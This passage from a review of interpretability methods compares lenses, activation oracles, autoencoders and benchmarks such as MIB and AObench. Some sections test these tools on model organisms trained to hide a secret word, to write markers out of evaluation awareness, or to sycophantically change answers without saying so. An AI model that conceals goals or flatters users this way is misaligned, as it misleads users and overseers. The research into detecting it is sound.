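The ranking again depends on the score. The oracle lens beats the J-lens version when a longer phrase containing the concept counts as a match, but loses when the phrase must match exactly. The looser score is fairer to the oracle lens, which produces descriptions rather than labels.

On the looser score, the R-lens version succeeded on about 67 prompts and the oracle lens on about 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every method failed at least 97% of the time because the layer tested comes just before the part of the network where these concepts become easy to read. The results are therefore a poor guide to which method would do better at a suitable layer.

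The methods differ more clearly in preparation time and expense. On Qwen3.6-27B, preparing Concept Lens took at most 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics processor, given an already fitted J-lens. The template lens took 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for text from a commercial model. From trial runs, the researchers estimate that the oracle lens would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer. If the methods were equally accurate, these differences would be a strong reason to prefer Concept Lens.

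### How much a win by the inventors shows

In all seven comparisons in the sample, the new method came first on its main score, at least on most of the models. This is unsurprising, because researchers whose method loses have a reason to keep adjusting it, to look for a task that suits it better or not to publish at all. A win shows that the method can beat certain rivals on a certain task after its inventors have tuned it. That is useful to know, especially when the margin is large and an intervention supports the result, as with the J-lens's swaps, but it doesn't show that the method would win on another task or that other people would get the same result.

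Results are better evidence when the authors had no reason to want them. The J-lens came last at forecasting, the R-lens brought no improvement on the smallest models, and Patchscopes beat iLens on Qwen3-4B. Rankings among the older methods are also useful because the authors gain little from whichever one ranks higher, though they have little reason to tune those methods carefully.

Results from different papers can't safely be combined into one ranking. For example, Patchscopes is the only method in both the AVPO test and the iLens test. On text tasks, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that it averaged higher than the J-lens on all five models, and Zhao and colleagues found that it scored far below every trained verbalizer. Combining these results would rank the J-lens below every trained verbalizer too. But neither group compared the J-lens with a trained verbalizer, and the two tests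 used Patchscopes with different prompts, one to list a single word and the other to answer a question.

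## Replications and tests by other researchers

Researchers have less reason to want a method to do well when someone else invented it. They also tend to focus on controls, which check whether a method could have scored well without reading the activation. Several of these controls changed what earlier scores seemed to show.

### Scoring methods by the edits they allow

An early test of this kind compared methods whose outputs look nothing alike. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, took the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and probes and wrote each as an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into features $z$, paired with a decoder, which turns edited features $z'$ back into an activation:

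$$z = xD, \qquad \hat{x}' = z'D^{-1}$$

For the logit lens, $D$ is the unembedding and each feature is the score of one token. This matrix has no exact inverse, so they used a pseudoinverse. An SAE already comes with a decoder. A probe has only one feature, so they added its direction to the activation. For the lenses and SAEs, they increased the chosen feature's value to a multiple of the largest feature's value, decoded the result and let the model continue writing.

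They tried ten topics, such as chess, coffee and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the model's text. A large enough edit can make a model produce almost any word, so they compared methods at equal edit sizes and had Llama 3.1 8B rate the coherence of the text. The correlation between its ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

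The two lenses generally did best. The logit lens succeeded in about 50% of cases and the tuned lens in about 60%, with the text still about as coherent as usual. SAEs and probes needed much larger edits. One problem with the SAEs was their labels, since a feature labelled as references to coffee might really respond to beans. The probes had classified every test sentence correctly, so their poor results are another case in which a classifier can read information that gives little control over the model.

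Prompting the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods. It also generally did best on three harder targets: religious language, gendered language and French. The logit lens couldn't be used for French, because no token stands for writing in French.

This test is better evidence about controlling a model than about reading its hidden states. It counts words in the output, which suits lenses because their directions are for writing particular tokens. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately chose easy topics to find out how well the methods do under good conditions. Prompting is a fair comparison for steering a model, but it doesn't show what an activation contains. The researchers didn't test Patchscopes, although Ghandeharioun, who had introduced it, was one of them.

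### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues examined the tasks that earlier papers had used to test verbalizers. One task is to name the currency a country uses. The input text names the country and the answer is common knowledge, so a model given the text can answer without an activation.

They compared Patchscopes and LatentQA with the same language model given only the text and the question. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

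| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LatentQA beat the text-only model on some tasks. On Llama, for example, it named an athlete's sport correctly in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for the text-only model. But the scoring favoured the verbalizers. An answer had to appear within 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier text-only model, and Patchscopes was allowed one attempt for each layer of the model.

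A good text-only score shows that a task doesn't require activations, but it doesn't explain how a verbalizer, which isn't given the text, can answer correctly. The inversion control tests whether activations preserve enough of the text to explain the verbalizer's score. Li and colleagues trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then ran the inverter on activations from the test tasks and gave the reconstructed text and the question to a language model that had no access to activations.

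The inversion procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA, when the inverter received the activations from every token. With a single activation, it matched Patchscopes on only half of the tasks, but Patchscopes was still allowed many attempts. When Patchscopes was limited to layer 15 and one attempt, it scored between 0.06 and 0.16 on the six tasks, while the inversion procedure scored between 0.09 and 0.31.

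The inversion control shows that text inversion could produce these scores, but not that verbalizers work that way. To find out, the researchers needed facts that were in only one of the two models' training data, so they invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained Llama on their biographies. In one version the attributes matched each name's associations, and LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%, so its earlier correct answers had apparently been guesses based on the names.

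In another version, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words, and every method scored zero, though this test was a little harsh because a verbalizer would have had to write words it had never encountered. In a more informative experiment, the researchers reversed the roles by training the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama, which had not learned them. A verbalizer that reported only what Llama had learned should have scored zero. LatentQA averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly above the 0.24 and 0.35 they scored when the model under study had learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain part of these scores. But the scores did not drop when the activations lacked the answers, which suggests that the verbalizers recognised the names and supplied the facts from their own training.

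Some later verbalizers can do more than reconstruct the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used Taboo models, which are model organisms trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers ran the same text through three Taboo models made from one base model, each with a different secret. A natural language autoencoder built for the base model gave a different answer for each. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time, and this one could not have learned the secrets in training because it was not trained on any of the three models.

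### Activation oracles on unfamiliar tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues also kept the text fixed, but they did so by comparing different states of a single model. They tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models, mostly the one for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Vagueness was the most common problem. The researchers asked the oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and Claude Opus classed 49% of the answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often made up. For example, on a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer referred to the letters of "BANANA".

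The researchers then designed three tasks in which the text near the activation didn't reveal the answer. In the first, the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", including for problems whose answers were 138 and −8,369.

In the second task, the oracle had to distinguish ordinary responses from ones in which the model had changed its answer to suit a preference the user had expressed, without mentioning that preference in its reasoning. The score was AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle scored 0.60 and a simple probe scored 0.77, although the researchers tested the probe on its own training data. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten prompts of each kind.

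The third task is the cleanest because the oracle read activations from identical words in different situations. The model received some problems in full and others with a necessary fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's responses to both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing fact. It also reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

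The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to change course mid-reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could work out from the preceding text. The researchers then edited 15 transcripts so that the model changed course for a different reason, but kept the words at the reading point the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The activation may well have carried the keyword, but a reader could also have found it in the transcript.

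Another check is to run an oracle without any activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes gave more information without activations than with them. It was evidently answering from its own knowledge, and its training had made it less likely to refuse.

The oracle did pass one hard test. When the researchers pushed the model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. Jakkli and colleagues count the study as evidence against using the released oracles as general safety tools, but they think the faults can be fixed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the oracle receives them. They report substantial gains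 in ease of use but only marginal ones in capability, measured partly on AObench, a set of tests they released.

A single-author study compared an oracle directly with other readouts. For *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï had a language model write a short true account of a conversation and then several false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge, also a language model, had to rank the true account above the false ones using only a readout of an activation. Sometimes the true account stands out without any evidence, so the score subtracts what the judge achieves with readouts from the wrong conversations:

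$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - s_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score with the right readout, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Evidence given to the judge | Gain |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 92–100% |
| Natural language autoencoder, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| Activation oracle | 19% |
| Natural language autoencoder, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

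The transcript is an upper limit here, not a competing method, because the conversation determines which account is true. With fewer than 100 conversations per model, the differences between the autoencoders and the oracle don't establish a ranking. The oracle also received one general request instead of a question about the disputed claims, so the test didn't use the oracle's main advantage.

The autoencoder's descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen. So they conveyed the subject but not which details were true. This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they checked claims against the text.

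Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. He established the ground truth by running the model again without the hint. A probe could find the hint's influence in the activation, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little from any of the three readouts. This failure matters more than the low scores on details of the conversation, because verbalizers would be most useful when the text doesn't contain the answer.

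### Oracles trained on the model they are meant to read

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model one wants to audit can make the oracle worse. Such training is an obvious remedy for an oracle that does badly on unfamiliar activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on different copies and asked each oracle to name the secret word. The results below are for the copies that were trained only on Taboo and gave helpful hints.

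| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot was specific to the secret word. The researchers trained a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". On this copy, an oracle from the "leaf" copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle from the "moon" copy did the reverse.

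The information still reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's activations identified the secret word far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training activation, whatever the question, and so never helped determine the answer.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model and five words, and the gaps were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. They also inserted activations at layer 18 of the oracle, whereas Karvonen and colleagues inserted them after the second layer. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent, especially if the oracle was trained on the model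 being audited.

### Two replications of the J-lens

Fitting the J-lens takes little enough compute that people outside large laboratories can do it. Two early attempts to reproduce its advantage came to opposite conclusions. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda describes a largely successful replication with Blank and Bhatia, who later introduced the R-lens with him. Anthropic had sent them a draft of the paper before it was published. A self-described beginner made the other attempt, writing the code with AI assistance and posting the results on a forum.

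| | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B | Replication on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 124 million |
| Texts used for fitting | 25 | 30, then 150 |
| Correct answer | intermediate concept | the model's next token; the next five tokens |
| Score for reading | harmonic mean of ranks | median rank; log-probability |
| Interventions | yes | no |
| Verdict | core claims replicated | J-lens lost at all 11 layers |

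The replication on Qwen succeeded only in part. Nanda's group made new versions of the six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues had used. The results clearly held up for misspellings and for questions in other languages. Scores were low on passages that evoke an unnamed idea, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked high. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues had found on Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to a possible mistake by the group or to a weaker model.

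Nanda's overall verdict also rests on other experiments. For example, swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. These results support the claim that Qwen stores intermediate concepts in a form the J-lens can partly access. They are weaker evidence of how much the J-lens outperforms other lenses. The arithmetic failure may not be just a mistake, since the J-lens mostly did worse than the logit lens on arithmetic in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' test.

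The implementation on GPT-2 appears sound. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and the derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million. On 60 new prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers and about the same at the other.

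This first result agrees with the original paper, where the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. The logit lens is especially hard to beat at this task on GPT-2, as the beginner's post acknowledges.

One of the post's own experiments casts doubt on the metric. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian, the J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and all of them were fillers such as commas. A lens that lists common tokens regardless of the activation can therefore do well at recovering the next token.

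The real disagreement is about later tokens. The J-lens predicted them worse than the logit lens did, although one would expect it to do better further ahead because it counts effects on all later positions. On GPT-2 small, at layer 9, it gave each of the next five tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, or a probability about 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller but grew from 5 nats for the nearest of these tokens to 7 for the furthest.

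This is evidence that the J-lens is poor at predicting even the tokens it was supposed to favour, at least on GPT-2. It is less clear how much this counts against using the J-lens to identify concepts. The tuned lens is trained to give realistic probabilities and the J-lens is not, so a large gap in log-probability may partly reflect the J-lens's overconfidence. The next five tokens are also mostly ordinary words. "Basketball" might appear anywhere in the paragraph after "Michael Jordan", and a test of fixed positions would usually miss it. A fairer test would check whether the words on the J-lens's list appear anywhere in the following text more often than those on the logit lens's list.

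Skipping the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the J-lens, instead of none, improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer, but a hasty replication could easily go wrong when one setting changes the result twentyfold.

Smaller tests mostly favour the J-lens, though by varying amounts. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, used the original paper's prompts and pass@k score. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, scoring 0.78 to 0.43 on misspellings, for example. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the model Minerva-7B suppressed. The J-lens found more of them at every depth, but overall there were only four cases that it caught and the logit lens missed, and none the other way round. This is weak evidence, because if the two lenses were equally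 good, four such cases would all favour the same lens one time in eight.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives examples of how much the gap between the J-lens and the logit lens can vary between models. In one, Qwen3.6-27B was describing a boot striking a ball while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens's top entries were bits of punctuation at about 0.001. On Huginn-0125, a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens gave the right word and the J-lens only made it more prominent. These are single examples, chosen as typical of each model.

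### How far a verdict depends on the model, metric and control

The clearest evidence that the choice of model matters comes from DoLa, a method built on the logit lens. DoLa is meant to make a model more truthful by comparing the model's final prediction with the logit lens's reading of an earlier layer. Its inventors tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% on a Pythia model, stayed the same on five models, and fell on the other three. The researchers tuned the settings for each model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak results.

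The logit lens may have read those models correctly even though DoLa failed on them. Using the same lens, Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, which leaves DoLa little to compare. But DoLa had seemed to work in general, and it turned out to depend on a pattern in one family of models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that interpretability results on model organisms also depend strongly on how researchers trained those models. An autoencoder's success on Taboo models is therefore only modest evidence that it would find a secret that arose in some other way.

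The way a method's output is scored can change how well it appears to work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the J-lens could predict, just before a response began, that a model organism would write a particular marker in it. The J-lens produces a ranked list of tokens, and turning that list into a prediction requires choosing which words count. The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.53 with Anthropic's readout, barely better than chance, and 0.72 with an extended word list. Someone who tried only the first readout might have concluded that the J-lens doesn't work for this purpose.

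The same researchers also tested an activation oracle on one of the four sets, ordinary chat conversations. It reached an AUC of only 0.56, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for the two versions of the J-lens. The oracle training did improve the score, since the underlying model reached 0.43 without it.

For verbalizers, the choice of control has probably changed more conclusions than the choice of model or metric. LatentQA scored 64%, but a model given only the text scored the same, and changing the model or metric would not have revealed this problem. Lenses have no knowledge beyond what their fitting gives them, so the main issue for them is which word counts as correct. The results of the two J-lens replications don't resolve their disagreement because the group working on Qwen scored intermediate concepts, while the beginner working on GPT-2 scored upcoming tokens. Neither result shows how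 the two tests would compare on the same model.

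## Shared benchmarks for interpretability methods

The two replications of the J-lens are hard to reconcile because each used its own model, prompts and score. A shared benchmark fixes these choices for everyone. Its organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code, usually keep some test examples secret, and score every method in the same way. Researchers can then compare a new method with older ones without rerunning the older ones themselves, possibly with bad settings.

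Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) in 2025. They think most interpretability methods do one or both of two jobs, and MIB has a track for each. Circuit localization means finding the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that carry out a task. Causal variable localization means finding where an activation holds a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition.

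### How MIB scores a method

Both tracks use the same four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave an apple to someone, and must supply "Mary". The other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is already in the prompt (a box is brown, so what colour is it?), and grade-school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the last two because researchers had not studied them as much.

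The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and, for circuits only, a model trained to contain a known circuit. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, which is a similar prompt with a different correct answer.

To test a circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. This pushes the model towards the other answer, so if the model still prefers the original one, the circuit must contain most of what matters. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

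$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the original answer outscores the counterfactual one, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. Suppose the margin is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit with a margin of 6 scores 1.25, which can happen if it leaves out parts of the model that reduce the margin.

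MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and computes two scores from the curve. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because it no longer behaves like the full model. CPR is therefore better for finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

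In the causal variable track, an entrant supplies a featurizer (a function that turns an activation into a new set of numbers), its inverse, and a list of which new numbers hold the variable. For example, MIB might pair the prompt "13 + 25", which needs no carrying, with "18 + 26", which does. It replaces the listed numbers for the first prompt with those from the second, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the model. If the listed numbers hold the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 48 instead of 38. The score is the share of prompt pairs where the output matches the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" follows the same logic.

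### Supervised features beat SAE features

The best of the original methods in this track was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the prompt pairs to learn a rotation of the activation that puts the variable into a few numbers. Other methods use a ready-made set of numbers and learn only which of them to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The continent questions come from RAVEL, an older benchmark that MIB adds to this track.

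| What the method swaps | Carried digit | Position of the right option | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 54 | 77 | 75 |
| Selected raw numbers of the activation | 47 | 66 | 68 |
| Selected SAE features | 38 | 58 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 37 | 53 | 62 |
| The whole activation | 35 | 46 | 53 |

SAE features did worse than the raw numbers on all three variables. Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found them no better than the raw numbers except for one variable in one model. This is a poor result for SAEs, which researchers developed because they thought the raw numbers were a bad unit of analysis. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found no advantage for probes built on SAE features.

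DAS learned its directions from labelled examples of the variable. The SAEs were trained without labels, which were used only afterwards to choose among their features. The result is therefore good evidence about which method to use when someone already knows which variable to look for. It provides little evidence about finding variables that nobody has thought of, which is much of the reason for using an SAE.

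Averaging over layers also affects the results here, as it did for the lenses. For the final answer to the multiple-choice questions, the five methods averaged between 65% and 94% on Llama, but each reached 99% or 100% at its best layer.

### Who has entered

Few other researchers have submitted methods to MIB. BlackboxNLP (2025), a workshop on interpreting language models, received 99 submissions in all and ran a shared task based on MIB. Arad and colleagues report that four teams entered the task, with ten methods. The teams were not fully independent, since one included four of MIB's creators and two others shared eight members.

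Three of the teams worked on circuits. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the best CPR. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of data to the next, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many results were also missing. The team with the best CPR had results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model.

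The fourth team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, its simpler version raised the score for continents from 75% to 84% and for countries from 58% to 70%, but didn't improve the score for the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featurizer can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. It can compute the variable from other information in the activation, much as a verbalizer can work out an answer from reconstructed text. MIB's score can't distinguish this from a real discovery. The simpler version has less capacity to compute a variable this way, so it is mildly reassuring that it did about as well as the more complex one.

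BlackboxNLP (2026) added a special track on reproducibility and reliability, along with a reproducibility challenge.

### Whether a lens or a verbalizer could enter

None of the ten methods in the shared task was a lens or a verbalizer. The entry rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) don't mention either, but the circuit track requires entrants to score every component or connection in the model, or mark each one as inside or outside the circuit. Lenses and verbalizers don't produce these scores or labels.

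Some lenses could probably enter the causal variable track with a few changes. Bhalla and colleagues have already written the logit lens as an encoder, with a pseudoinverse as the decoder. Without the final normalisation and softmax, the tuned lens and the J-lens are also simple enough to invert in this way. For the continent questions, the entrant could list the scores for "Europe", "Asia" and so on as the numbers to swap. But a model has far more tokens than numbers per activation, so changing a few token scores usually changes others too. The carried digit has no obvious token. MIB would also be testing the lens's directions, while users mostly read its ranked list of tokens. iLens would be harder to enter, because it runs the model's own layers and has no ready inverse.

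An activation oracle can't enter MIB because its answers can't be converted back into activations. A natural language autoencoder has a reconstructor that converts descriptions back into activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it when they changed a rabbit to a mouse in a description. An entrant could likewise change "Europe" to "Asia". But MIB requires a fixed list of numbers to swap, which a text description doesn't provide, so natural language autoencoders would need different rules.

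### Benchmarks for narrower questions

Four other benchmarks each test one job. The table draws on short descriptions by Barez and colleagues, Arad and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it compares | How it checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | sparse autoencoders | reconstruction of activations, plus interventions such as removing gender bias |
| RAVEL | ways of isolating one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country | swapping the attribute and checking the model's answer |
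| AxBench | ways of steering a model towards a given concept | whether the steering works |
| InterpBench | ways of finding circuits | comparison with a circuit that researchers trained into the model |

MIB's fifth model comes from InterpBench. Because the connections in this model's circuit are known, MIB can score a method on it by AUC, with those connections as the positive cases.

### AObench

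AObench is much closer to the subject of hidden-state readouts. Bauer and colleagues released it in 2026 to measure what a good activation oracle should be able to do. It has eleven tasks:

| Task | What the oracle must do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | answer differently for identical tokens that followed different earlier text |
| Missing information | notice that a problem lacks a fact the model needs |
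| Sycophancy | detect that the model is telling users what they want to hear |
| Taboo | name a secret word that the model avoids |
| PersonaQA | identify the instructions that shape the model's behaviour |
| MMLU prediction | predict which answer the model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning |
| Number prediction | name the numbers involved in an equation |
| Backtracking | predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |
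| Hallucination | describe the reasoning without inventing details |
| Vagueness | describe the reasoning specifically enough that the description could be wrong |
| Domain confusion | identify what sort of problem the model is working on |

Bauer and colleagues chose the tasks partly to resist text inversion, and they consider activation sensitivity an especially clean test. An oracle that used only the tokens under its activations would give the same answer every time and fail. But an activation can also preserve some of the earlier text, so an oracle could pass by reconstructing that text, without reading anything the model had computed. The test therefore shows that an oracle uses its activations but doesn't rule out text inversion. The secret word in Taboo is a stronger control, provided hints in the text don't reveal it. Domain confusion doesn't control for text inversion, since an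 oracle that reconstructed the problem could identify its topic, but it is useful for detecting oracles that can't do even that.

The scores are scaled so that guessing gets zero. With training runs of equal length, the original oracle recipe scored 0.244 and the improved one 0.435. The largest single step, to 0.310, came from replacing the LatentQA questions. To write the new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and asked a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The improved oracles were also less vague, and inserting the activations more strongly raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%.

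The same team built the benchmark and the new recipe, and both rely heavily on questions about a model's written reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on material that resembles the test. Bauer and colleagues add that the language models they use as judges are unreliable on open-ended answers. But the ranking of the recipes stayed the same when they repeated their main runs with different random seeds.

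They also found that the way people run an oracle can change how well it appears to work. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. Qwen3-8B, given the full text and no activations, scored in between, so the oracle did worse than this text-only baseline with one activation and better with fifty.

On a sycophancy task, the oracle was right only half the time but had an AUC of 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything, but it gave "Yes" a higher score when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't. Bauer and colleagues think this bias largely explains Jakkli and colleagues' near-chance results. It can't explain all of them, because the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues found for sycophancy was already an AUC, although from only twenty prompts.

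Bauer and colleagues mention the most important control only in a footnote. They trained a model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this comparison once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up, AObench scores would mostly measure what a trained model could also work out from the text. An oracle could still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or for auditing a model that differs from the one reading it.

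Bauer and colleagues report AObench scores only for variants of the activation oracle, and they used the text-only Qwen3-8B as a baseline for a single task. On a separate set of tasks about written reasoning, they compared oracles with linear probes. Oracles trained for those tasks matched the probes but never clearly beat them. This is discouraging for oracles because a probe takes far less computation to train, though it can only answer the question it was trained on.

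AObench could test other readouts more easily than MIB could. LatentQA and UAV already answer questions about activations. A language model could read an autoencoder's description or a lens's word list and answer from that, as the judge did in Denamganaï's comparison. The organisers would have to choose one language model for every method, because a better reader can make a readout look better.

### Families of methods that benchmarks leave uncompared

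Some benchmarks compare different kinds of method. One of MIB's two tracks put supervised directions, SAE features, principal components and raw numbers through the same test. RAVEL can also accept any method that isolates an attribute, and AxBench any method that steers a model. SAEBench and the results on AObench only rank variants of one kind of method. The same is largely true of InterpBench and MIB's circuit track, where all the entries are ways of finding circuits.

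The complaint is mostly justified for readout methods. None of the six benchmarks was designed to compare lenses with verbalizers. The closest thing to a shared benchmark for lenses is the set of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues wrote for the J-lens. Researchers reused or imitated those prompts in several later tests but scored the results differently. Agreeing on a scoring method would have taken very little effort and made their results much easier to compare.

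### Planted answers and natural models

Even a benchmark with fixed rules needs correct answers to score methods against. Researchers can get these by training a known circuit or secret into a model, but the result may be unlike anything that arises in ordinary training. An ordinary model avoids this problem, but nobody knows the correct answers for it.

MIB's own results show that the ranking of two methods can depend on the model and metric used to compare them. Two of its baselines estimate how important each connection in a model is. EAP with mean ablation estimates the effect of replacing a connection's signal with an average. EAP-IG-inputs uses the signal from the counterfactual prompt instead, and refines the estimate by perturbing the input embeddings. On the model with the planted circuit, EAP with mean ablation had the better AUC, 0.78 against 0.71. On the ordinary models, EAP-IG-inputs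 had the better CMD in ten of eleven cases.

There was only one planted model, so this result could be specific to it. The two scores also measure different things. CMD replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations, so it probably favours a method that estimates the effect of exactly that replacement. Still, the two sets of results, seen separately, would lead readers to choose different methods.

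Interventions can partly make up for the lack of known correct answers, because a wrong account of a model should predict the wrong changes in its output. But researchers still have to guess how the model works. For example, MIB's test for the carried digit assumes that the model adds numbers by carrying. On Gemma-2 2B, no method scored above 44%, even at its best layer. The methods may have failed to find the digit, or Gemma may not add by carrying.

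Using small models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Barez and colleagues describe studies of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers proposed an explanation in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third group found in 2025 that both were incomplete. A benchmark that used the 2023 explanation as its answer key would have penalised methods that improved on it.

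One response is to test methods on both kinds of model, as MIB does, and to trust a method more if it does well on both. Planted answers can also be more useful for setting a minimum requirement than for ranking methods. A method that can't find a secret deliberately trained into a model is unlikely to find a subtler one, though it might if the training stored the planted secret in an unnatural form. Training the same secret into models in several ways would help, since *The Model Organism Lottery* found that results depend strongly on the training. Tests of hidden behaviours, in which investigators have to discover what is wrong with a model, also depend on planted answers.

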